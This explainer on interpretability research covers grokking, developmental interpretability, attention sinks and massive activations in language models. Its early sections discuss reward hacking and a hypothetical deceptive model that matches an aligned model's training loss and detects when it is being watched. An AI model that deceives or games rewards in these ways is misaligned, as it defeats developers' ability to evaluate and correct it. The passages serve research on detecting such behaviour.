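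In the modular addition network, too, the circuit for the rule grew long before the test loss fell. A developer who could track such circuits in a large model might notice a dangerous capability before the model showed it. As an example of why this would be useful, Nanda and colleagues cite a finding by Pan and colleagues that increasing a model's parameter count by as little as 30% could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend.

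### Developmental interpretability

Researchers can compute restricted loss and excluded loss only if they already know the algorithm the network learned. *Developmental interpretability*, a research programme that Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for measures that don't require this knowledge. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, to study how structure forms during training.

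Its main tool is the *local learning coefficient*, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings near the trained ones that raise the loss by less than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For a single weight w with loss w², this volume is a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, and λ is only 1/4. A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and in this theory such a solution is considered simple.

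Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use λ to argue that training could produce a misaligned model even from flawless data. They compare a simple, misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v that fits the data slightly better. In Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights after seeing n examples, the balance between them is approximately

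log(P(u)/P(v)) ≈ (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ) n

where ℓ is the average loss per example. The simple solution gains from the first term and loses from the second, which grows faster. If the difference in λ is 10 and the difference in loss is 0.01, the misaligned solution is more probable until n reaches about 9,100. After that, the aligned one is.

Developers mostly try to align models by choosing their training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires understanding how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. Testing can't replace this understanding, because networks that perform equally well in training may behave differently on other inputs.

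The formula applies to Bayesian learning, whereas real training adjusts one set of weights step by step. As evidence that the idea carries over, they cite Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers on linear regression problems. Those networks first approached a solution that generalised, with a low λ, and later settled on one that memorised, with a higher λ, which is the reverse of grokking. The formula also doesn't fully explain grokking itself. The memorised solution and the rule fit the training data almost equally well, so if the rule is simpler, it should be more probable from the start. The long period of memorisation must come from how training moves through the possible weights, which the formula leaves out.

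Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections to their programme. The first is that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that engineers also built steam engines by tinkering, until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison supports the need for some theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. They answer the second objection, that networks may be too complicated to understand, by pointing to the interpretable structure that SAEs have found in large language models, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach.

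### Has any measure given a warning?

No progress measure has yet warned anyone of an unknown change in a large model. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, as it was for modular addition. The evidence for λ is also retrospective. Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in λ during training coincide with known stages of development in transformers, but they matched the two after training.

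Retrospective studies do show that internal changes can come before improvements in performance outside arithmetic. Chen and colleagues studied language models that learn by filling in missing words. Attention heads that follow the syntax of a sentence appeared before the models improved on a grammar test, and suppressing these heads delayed the improvement. Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still flat. A developer would also need to know the rate of false alarms, meaning how often an internal measure changes and no jump in performance follows. Such studies can't easily show this, because they start from runs in which a jump took place.

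Wang and colleagues came closest to finding something unknown. They tracked a version of λ for each attention head in a two-layer transformer, and the heads separated into types that nobody had specified in advance. This led them to an undocumented circuit for "multigrams", common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens between them. So a measure that presupposes no mechanism can help discover one. However, the calculation takes a lot of compute, nobody has used it beyond toy models, and finding a circuit is easier than predicting what it will do.

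Forecasts based on behaviour have done better. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes a capability appear in weaker models than it would without fine-tuning. They could use the size of this shift to predict whether the capability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Jones and colleagues predicted the risk of rare harmful answers across up to a thousand times more queries than they had sampled. Both methods require the forecaster to name the capability or harm first, which scenario-based analysis does well. Internal signals have had some success with fine-tuning, where persona features can predict broad misalignment.

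Nanda and colleagues saw three ways their approach might still extend to large models. If researchers learn to reverse-engineer large models in detail, they can turn parts of the mechanisms into progress measures, as Nanda's team did for addition. If they can fully understand only small models, they can use these to guess what to track in large ones, much as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads. If people can't understand large models at all, automated methods or task-independent measures might still work.

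The second route seems the most realistic, and they call it relatively plausible. Its obvious gap is that researchers can't use small models to learn to recognise a capability that only large models have. Measures like λ could in principle fill that gap by signalling that something has changed. But a developer would still have to find out what changed, and whether it is dangerous, before deciding to stop an expensive training run.

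Grokking has therefore changed research more than practice. Nanda later reviewed the post and wrote that its main effect was to prove that researchers could reverse-engineer a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network. He also thought people overrated grokking as a guide to language models. Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves the field out, even though its lead author, Rohin Shah, had worked on the circuit-efficiency explanation.

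### From arithmetic to deception

Two results from the grokking experiments are solid, at least for small networks. Different algorithms can produce almost the same training loss, so researchers can't tell from the loss which one a network is using. Behaviour can also lag far behind internal change.

Nanda and Lieberum extended the point about training loss to deception. A deceptive model would have an incentive to produce exactly the answers that an aligned model would, so the two would have the same loss. This argument by analogy is weakest on detection, where it is most needed. An ordinary test on new sums exposes a network that has only memorised its answers, but a deceptive model would pass such a test. The tests in the grokking experiments did miss the growing circuit for the rule, but only because the memorised solution overwhelmed its effect on the output, not because of any concealment.

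We also can't infer from the analogy which way a model's motives would change. Weight decay favoured the rule over memorisation, but nobody knows whether an honest model or a deceptive one would need smaller weights. Human values are complicated, and a shortcut that only appears to follow them might be simpler. But a deceptive model also has to detect when people are watching and predict what they want to see, which an honest model could do without. Grokking makes it more believable that a network could replace one mechanism with another late in training while its training loss barely moves, but we can't estimate from it how likely this is to happen to a model's motives.

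## Why do language models attend so heavily to the first token?

In Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to a marker at the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports this figure and calls such attention in many ways "wasted", since the marker is the same in every prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes such attention sinks in image models too, where they form on patches of plain background.

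### Weights that must sum to one

An attention head gives each token it can see a score, and softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The numerators for all the tokens add up to the denominator, so the weights sum to one whatever the scores are. If the head subtracts 10 from every score, the numerators and the denominator shrink by the same factor, and the weights don't change.

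The head therefore always adds a weighted average of value vectors to the residual stream, even when no token in the text is relevant to it. Suppose it sees three ordinary tokens, each with a score of 0. Each gets a third of the weight, and the head writes the average of their values, which is useless to the rest of the network. Now put a first token with a score of 8 in front of them. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, its weight is

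w₁ = 2,981 / (2,981 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.999

and each ordinary token gets about 0.0003. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head now adds almost nothing. It can still do its job when something relevant turns up. If one of the ordinary tokens had a score of 12, it would take about 98% of the weight. The first token works as an off switch that a strong match overrides.

Real models resemble this example. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they produce high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. In GPT-2, an older model, the sink depends on a fixed vector that each head adds to every query. Setting this vector to zero drastically weakens the sink, according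 to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026).

### What happened when the first tokens disappeared

Researchers had noticed by 2019 that the language model BERT attends heavily to uninformative tokens, but the name "attention sink" came from an engineering failure described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). Xiao and colleagues wanted a chatbot to keep working through a conversation of any length. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens and delete the rest.

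That worked until the first tokens dropped out of the cache, and then the model's predictions became much worse. Xiao and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

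The content of a book's first four tokens can hardly matter that much thousands of words later. In a test, replacing them with four line breaks still gave a perplexity of only 5.60, so the model needed something in those positions to attend to.

In the example above, deleting the first token raises the weight of each ordinary token from about 0.03% to 33%, a thousandfold increase. Heads that had written almost nothing to the residual stream begin to write irrelevant averages into it, which later layers then take as input.

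Some models suffered much more than others. On a longer test of 400,000 tokens, the perplexities were:

| First tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 17.90 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 12.12 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 12.12 |

Pythia and Falcon got worse but didn't collapse. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens, and suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens because their training texts didn't all begin with the same token. In this table, though, only Llama-2-7B clearly needed more than one token.

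Their method, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens. Models from all four families stayed stable over four million tokens with this method. It was also up to 22 times faster than the only alternative that had worked, which recomputes the recent keys and values for every new token. In a continuous stream of easy science questions, the chat version of Llama-2-70B answered 0.12% correctly with the plain window and 91.37% with StreamingLLM, compared with 91.29% when it saw each question separately. StreamingLLM doesn't lengthen the model's memory, so the model still loses anything that has left the window.

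MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account of the discovery by one of the researchers, reports that Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA soon added the method, which preserves the sinks, to their software for running language models.

### An off switch for idle heads

Barbero and colleagues found a clear example of the off switch in the first layer of Google's language model Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the beginning of the text. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the marker has the smallest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and very little change otherwise. Researchers call the latter behaviour a "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

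One head doesn't tell us much about thousands of others. Gu and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by training small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, under many different conditions. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In some models they changed how attention works:

| Attention | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
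|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights free to take any sum | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.24% | 3.74 |

In the second row, the sink moved to the extra key, which drew heavy attention from 73% of heads. The researchers then replaced this key's zero value vector with a fixed nonzero one and tried increasingly long versions of it. With the longest version of one such vector, only 1.5% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 26% used the first token again. The off-switch account predicts this, because attending to a key with a large value vector would change the residual stream.

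The last two rows show that the cause lies in the normalisation. The sigmoid function converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks almost vanished when the researchers used it alone and came back when they rescaled the weights to sum to one. They repeated the comparison with models of one billion parameters. Sigmoid attention without rescaling cut the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. (Heads whose weights don't sum to one need a substitute measure, so the researchers rescaled the weights for the count only.)

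Models have to learn to form sinks, however, because softmax doesn't produce them by itself. Under Gu and colleagues' standard settings, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. They appeared later and more weakly when the learning rate was low, and not at all when the researchers cut the amount of training text far enough. Weight decay, which is important for grokking, encouraged sinks but wasn't required. Sinks appeared in 15% of heads without weight decay and in 41% with fairly strong weight decay. At the strongest setting, almost no heads had sinks, but the model was also learning badly.

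The data also affect where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second token. When they put the same token in second or third place in every text, the sink formed on that token. The sink usually forms on the first token, probably because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first is the only token that all the others in the text can attend to. Xiao and colleagues similarly explain that training can turn the earliest tokens into sinks more easily because nearly all the others can attend to them.

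The meaning of the text has little to do with why models attend so heavily to the first token. Llama 3 8B still had attention sinks in 91% of its heads when it was given random tokens. The sinks disappeared when the text was a single token repeated, because all the copies then have the same internal vectors and the model can't tell them apart.

### A brake on mixing

The off-switch account explains what a sink does for one head, but not why a model would keep so many heads switched off. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this keeps the tokens distinct. A deep model repeatedly copies information between tokens through attention. If every head mixed freely, the tokens' vectors would become more and more alike until the model could no longer distinguish them. Mathematicians have proved an extreme version of this for simplified transformers without residual connections or nonlinear steps, in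 which the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. A head that attends to a sink does hardly any mixing, so sinks slow this convergence.

Barbero and colleagues expressed this as a formula for the upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. Information can travel from the changed token to the other by many routes through intermediate tokens. The formula multiplies the attention weights along each route, then adds up the products. Longer texts and larger models have more routes, so the researchers predicted that both would have stronger sinks.

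To test the prediction about length, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces developed essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces developed many. All reached similar losses. This is the best evidence for the account, because little apart from length changed. The off-switch account alone doesn't obviously predict this result, since a head can also have nothing to fetch in a short text.

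The evidence that larger models have more attention sinks is weaker. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the marker in three Llama 3.1 models. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues used a lower threshold to compare models of different sizes in five families, and found that sinks clearly increased with size only in Pythia.

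Barbero and colleagues also changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and tracked how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they left out the beginning marker. Losing a brake on the spread of information would have this effect, but general damage to the model could too. In their experiments, models that had always seen a marker in first place did very badly without it, with the loss rising from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

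The two accounts are compatible, because an idle head adds nothing to the mixing and so can help a model that needs to limit it. Neither account shows that a softmax model *must* have sinks, since training might produce them even if another solution would work equally well.

### When a sink is unavoidable

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a model can't solve one kind of task without an attention sink. The task is modeled on what the apostrophe head does. Each input starts with a marker, followed by ordinary tokens and one trigger token at a random position. Every token except the marker carries random numbers as its content. The model must output the average content of all the tokens so far, except the marker, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

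The main theorem covers models with one softmax attention layer. As such a model's worst-case error approaches zero, the attention weight on the marker must approach one at every position except the trigger, for all but a vanishing share of inputs.

Ran-Milo argues by contradiction. If a nearly perfect model gave some ordinary tokens a substantial share of its attention at a position where it should output zero, its value map, the set of weights that turns tokens into value vectors, would have to shrink those tokens to almost nothing. (Their value vectors can't cancel one another out instead, because the model must also be right on shorter inputs, where there are fewer vectors to cancel with.) But the model uses the same value map at the trigger, where the correct output depends on those tokens' content. Take two inputs that each consist of the marker, one ordinary token and the trigger.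 If the ordinary token's content is 2 in one input and 6 in the other, and the trigger's is 0 in both, the correct averages are 1 and 3. A model that shrinks both ordinary tokens to almost nothing can't produce different answers, so it isn't nearly perfect.

The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must put almost all its attention on the marker at some position other than the trigger, but the theorem doesn't identify which layer. Ran-Milo also shows that the task itself doesn't require a sink. A one-layer model with *ReLU attention*, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task perfectly without ever attending to the marker.

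Ran-Milo's experiments used sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test inputs with the trigger in eighth place, a trained one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the marker at every position except the trigger's. A ReLU model was about as accurate but put almost no attention on the marker. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, some heads formed strong sinks, but at least one put almost no attention on the marker.

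The proof makes assumptions that language models don't meet: the model contains only attention layers, its output must be almost exactly zero until the trigger appears, and its error must be tiny even in the worst case. A language model needs to predict well on average and can tolerate a little noise from an idle head. Barbero and colleagues' models trained on 128-token texts had comparable losses without strong sinks. So the theorem explains why a head like the apostrophe head needs a sink, but not why nearly 80% of the heads in the largest Llama have one.

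If a head needs to output almost nothing most of the time, penalising attention to the first token may make the head perform worse or cause the model to form an attention sink elsewhere. Ran-Milo recommends changing the attention mechanism so that heads can output almost nothing without a sink.

### Other ways to switch off a head

The simplest change is to add 1 to the denominator of softmax, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023:

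wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Lowering all the scores now reduces the total weight. Under ordinary softmax, the weights of three tokens with scores of −8 would add up to 100%, but here they add up to only 0.1%. The extra 1 has the same effect as an invisible token whose key and value are both zero.

Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way and found that it still used its first tokens as sinks. With the first four tokens in its cache, it did as well as an ordinary model, with a perplexity of 18.01 against 18.05. Without them, its perplexity was 29,214, compared with 27.87 for the ordinary model. A third model was trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text. It needed no other initial tokens in its cache to reach a perplexity of 18.01, and did about as well as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks.

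OpenAI built a related device into gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Each head has one learned number b:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

*Heads of Security* (2026), which adds further controls to this mechanism, explains that the model discards b's share of the attention and doesn't rescale the rest. With b = 8 and three tokens scoring 0, the tokens again get about 0.1% in total, but no real token receives the other 99.9%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's proposal and the paper by Xiao and colleagues.

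Even so, gpt-oss has sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in gpt-oss-20b their strength rises and falls from layer to layer. This may be because tokens can attend to the whole text in every other layer and only to nearby tokens in the others. The paper's hypothesis is that sinks remain because b has no value vector, so a head can't use it to write a constant into the residual stream and still relies on the first token's massive activations.

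That can't be the whole explanation, because the extra key in Gu and colleagues' experiment also had a value of zero, and it replaced the first-token sink completely. A more important difference may be that a key's score depends on the query, so an extra key can attract some tokens more strongly than others. Miller's 1 and OpenAI's b are the same for every token, a limitation that MIT HAN Lab also points out. In the published comparisons, learned keys and sink tokens took over the sink, but the two fixed terms didn't. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a GPT-2 model with extra learned keys and values gave them most of its attention, which fits this pattern. These models differ greatly in size and training, however, so the pattern is only suggestive.

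*Gated attention* leaves softmax as it is and adds a control afterwards. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate:

output = σ(xW) × (weighted average of the values)

Here x is the current token's vector, W is a set of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, so the gate lies between 0 and 1. When a head has no useful output for a token, its gate can be near 0, so it no longer matters which tokens the head attended to. In the most effective version, every entry of the output vector has its own gate.

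The gates cut the share of attention that went to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. They also improved the models. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because adding four more experts to the ordinary model took twice as many new parameters as the gates but lowered perplexity only to 5.96. A simpler version, with one gate per head, added 1.6 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.79. The gates slowed the model by less than 2%.

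Gated models were also more stable in training. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate for a 48-layer model, the ordinary version's perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated version's hardly changed. The gated models also performed better on texts longer than those they had trained on, gaining more than 10 points on a long-text benchmark.

Sinks may not have been holding the ordinary models back by that much, because gates also make each head's calculation more flexible. They put a nonlinear step between two linear ones that would otherwise collapse into one. Qiu and colleagues also tried a version that adds a term to the head's output and so can't scale that output down to zero. Perplexity still fell to 5.82, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't come from switching heads off.

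Among released models, gpt-oss is the clearest example of a built-in sink term. Qiu's team, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, has also released its gated models. Ran-Milo notes that models based on Mamba, an alternative to attention, don't have sinks either. Companies rarely publish this level of detail about their closed models, so outsiders can't tell how many still use the first token to switch attention heads off.

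## What are massive activations, and do they cause attention sinks?

An attention sink forms on the first token whatever the word is, so that token's internal vector must share some feature across texts. In many models, that feature is a few very large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* named these values and loosely defined an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's residual stream.

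When Llama-2-7B reads a short sentence, each layer's output contains about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive. The largest magnitudes in three models were:

| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 0.3 |

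A model's massive activations appear in the same dimensions in every text. Llama-2-7B has them in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Llama-2-13B has them in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token. In Mixtral they also appear on other punctuation and on words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

### Zero and the mean

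The values hardly change from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141. To find out whether such steady numbers matter, the researchers overwrote them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. They tried two replacements, zero and each activation's own average:

| Replacement | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
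|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

The two replacements have such different effects because massive activations work like bias terms. Many steps in a network have the form y = Wx + b, where the bias b is a constant that the network adds regardless of the input x. Massive activations are also nearly constant, so they carry almost no information about the text, and replacing them with their averages changes little. Setting them to zero makes the model fail because it removes a constant that every later layer depends on.

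This shows that the models depend on the constants once trained, but a language model may not need to develop them. The researchers' GPT-2 model with extra learned keys and values developed no massive activations and performed as well as the ordinary version. A third GPT-2, with a learned sink token at the start of the text, still developed them. The dependence also varies among trained models. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites later work in which suppressing massive activations did not harm every model.

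### One layer writes them and another removes them

Massive activations usually appear abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) traces them to one early layer in models of different sizes and families. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activations grow by a factor of several hundred at layer 7. The MLP produces most of the increase, and the normalisation step before it affects how large the activations become.

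The MLP can do this because in most current models it multiplies two versions of its input together:

MLP(h) = W₃(SiLU(W₁h) × W₂h)

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are sets of learned weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If one entry of h is very large, both factors grow in proportion to it, so the output grows with its square.

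Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified the entry in the MLP's input that triggers massive activations in each of six models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is dimension 894. For the first token of one random text, this entry was 8.8 when it reached the MLP, while all the token's other entries were below 2 in magnitude. The MLP's output contained massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model. The researchers then gave the MLP vectors of random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number to dimension 894, but not when they moved it to dimension 0 or 1742.

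Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, had described the same squaring effect, but they attributed it to a particular direction of the whole input vector. They also assumed that SiLU leaves the relevant numbers almost unchanged, which Mao and colleagues found to be approximately true in only one of their six models. The squaring doesn't depend on that assumption. Massive activations don't depend on this kind of MLP either. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of all its MLPs, activations still reached 637, though they grew over several layers.

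The first token usually sets off the process because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same fixed calculation to it in every text, and training can adjust that calculation to push the token's representation towards values that trigger the MLP. Sun and colleagues put each of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in the first position, and 31,887 of them developed massive activations. The same items rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention affects them much as it does a first token.

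Once a layer writes a massive activation, the activation persists because the middle layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP in layer 2 writes the massive activations, and the MLP in layer 31 removes them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

### What normalisation does to a huge number

Before each attention module and each MLP, most current models apply RMS normalisation, which divides every entry of a vector by the root mean square of all its entries:

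RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, all of size 1. Dividing them by their root mean square, which is 1, changes nothing. If one entry grows to 2,000, the root mean square rises to √((4,095 + 4,000,000) / 4,096), or about 31. After the division, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.03.

The next layer therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the token is. If a second token had the same 2,000 but the opposite sign in all its other entries, the two vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Making the large entry bigger changes little, because at 4,000 it would still come out at 64.

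Real models also multiply each normalised entry by a learned weight, which makes the numbers smaller but leaves the pattern the same. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the first token's vector in Llama-2-7B after this step and found one entry of 1.26, while the others averaged 0.005.

An attention head computes the token's key from this vector, so the key is also nearly the same in every text. Training can then align a head's queries with that key, so that the head gives the token a high score regardless of the text. The token's value vector is nearly constant too, which suits a head that should add almost nothing most of the time.

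### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Given this mechanism, massive activations seem to cause sinks. The 2024 paper concluded that they do, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still describes sinks as a consequence of them.

Li and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the norm of the first token's vector jumps at the input to the layer where the sink appears. They call this large norm a critical precursor of the sink. When they stopped the eleventh token from attending to earlier ones, it became a sink too. Their explanation is that attention averages the values of many tokens, which evens out their differences, but a token that attends only to itself keeps its full variation, and this variation triggers the MLP.

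They confirmed this by enlarging the deviation of the eleventh token's attention output from the average value vector. The larger the deviation, the stronger the sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not produce a sink, so a larger vector at that stage isn't enough to cause one.

These experiments are good evidence that the lack of averaging leads to sinks. They are weaker evidence that massive activations cause the sinks, because both interventions act before the massive activations form. In principle, the changed attention output could produce the sink through another mechanism and the massive activations as a side effect.

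Other researchers have changed the massive activations more directly. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped three of the dimensions that contain them in Llama-3-8B, and the sink disappeared. Mao and colleagues overwrote the first token's entry in dimension 894 with a sufficiently negative number. The massive activations vanished, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%. The remaining 46% may not all be a sink, because the measure includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 100%. In a ten-token sentence, even perfectly uniform attention would give the first token 29%.

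Sun and colleagues trained new models instead of editing finished ones. They trained a Llama-style model with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training with one part of the design changed:

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary normalisation | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each module's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
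| The same, but normalising attention inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Ordinary normalisation, loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra normalisation limits how much a module can write to the residual stream at once. Adding it reduced the largest activation by 86% but hardly changed the share of heads with sinks. This alone doesn't settle whether sinks depend on massive activations, because in the worked example an entry of 520 would still become about 63.5 after normalisation and leave the others at 0.12, so a sink could form in the usual way. How far the example applies depends on the size of the other activations, which aren't in the table.

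DynamicTanh squeezes each entry into a limited range separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the rest. A massive activation therefore cannot produce a constant key in the usual way, yet the model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the ordinary one. Sun and colleagues found that it still used the first token as its fixed reference point, but through a different strategy.

The last row shows the opposite combination, with activations ten times larger and most of the sinks gone. In this case, training counted only predictions made after a long stretch of text. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text, which is less useful to a model trained only on long contexts.

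Two smaller results also suggest that massive activations and attention sinks are separable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a training change called V-scale, which weakens the training signal that passes through the value vectors. V-scale suppresses massive activations, but sinks persist. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a gate cut the largest activation by 52%. Attention to sinks fell by 17%, which is within the variation between training runs.

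Gates can also reduce massive activations and sinks together. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gating the attention output of Pythia-410M cut its peak activation from 643 to 157 and weakened its sinks. When Sun and colleagues gated each channel of the attention output, as Qiu and colleagues had done, only 4.5% of heads had sinks and the largest activation was 202. This suggests some influence in the other direction, because a model that can switch off its heads by other means needs massive activations less. This can't be the full explanation, since the model trained on long contexts had few sinks and the larger activations.

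Massive activations cause sinks only in particular trained models. Llama-3-8B learned to build the sink's key from them, so its sink depends on them, and it cannot learn another method when a researcher suddenly removes them. A network trained without them can learn to form sinks another way. Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks in general. The mechanism also varies among trained models. Li found that GPT-2 and Pythia, which use an older form of normalisation, implement the same function elsewhere.

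### Models that mix two kinds of attention

The attention described so far compares each token with every token before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. *Linear attention* replaces those comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. It needs less computation but is worse at recalling details, so some recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, alternate layers of linear attention with layers of ordinary, or "full", attention.

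In such hybrids, massive activations appear and disappear across layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied five kinds of linear attention, each at two model sizes, with full attention in one layer out of twelve. They tracked the token that received the most attention in each text. In at least 99.4% of cases, its activations peaked immediately before a full-attention layer. In one peak they traced in detail, layer 11 wrote a huge number, the token acted as a sink in layer 12, and layer 12 then added a number of the opposite sign, which cancelled most of the first.

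The position of the peak depends on where the model uses full attention. Su and colleagues trained small models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, and the peak always formed just before it. When full-attention layers are closer together, the activations have fewer layers in which to fall. In one 1.3-billion-parameter design, the linear layers retained on average 18% of the peak height when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% at one in six and 78% at one in three. With full attention in every layer, the peaks merge into the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters.

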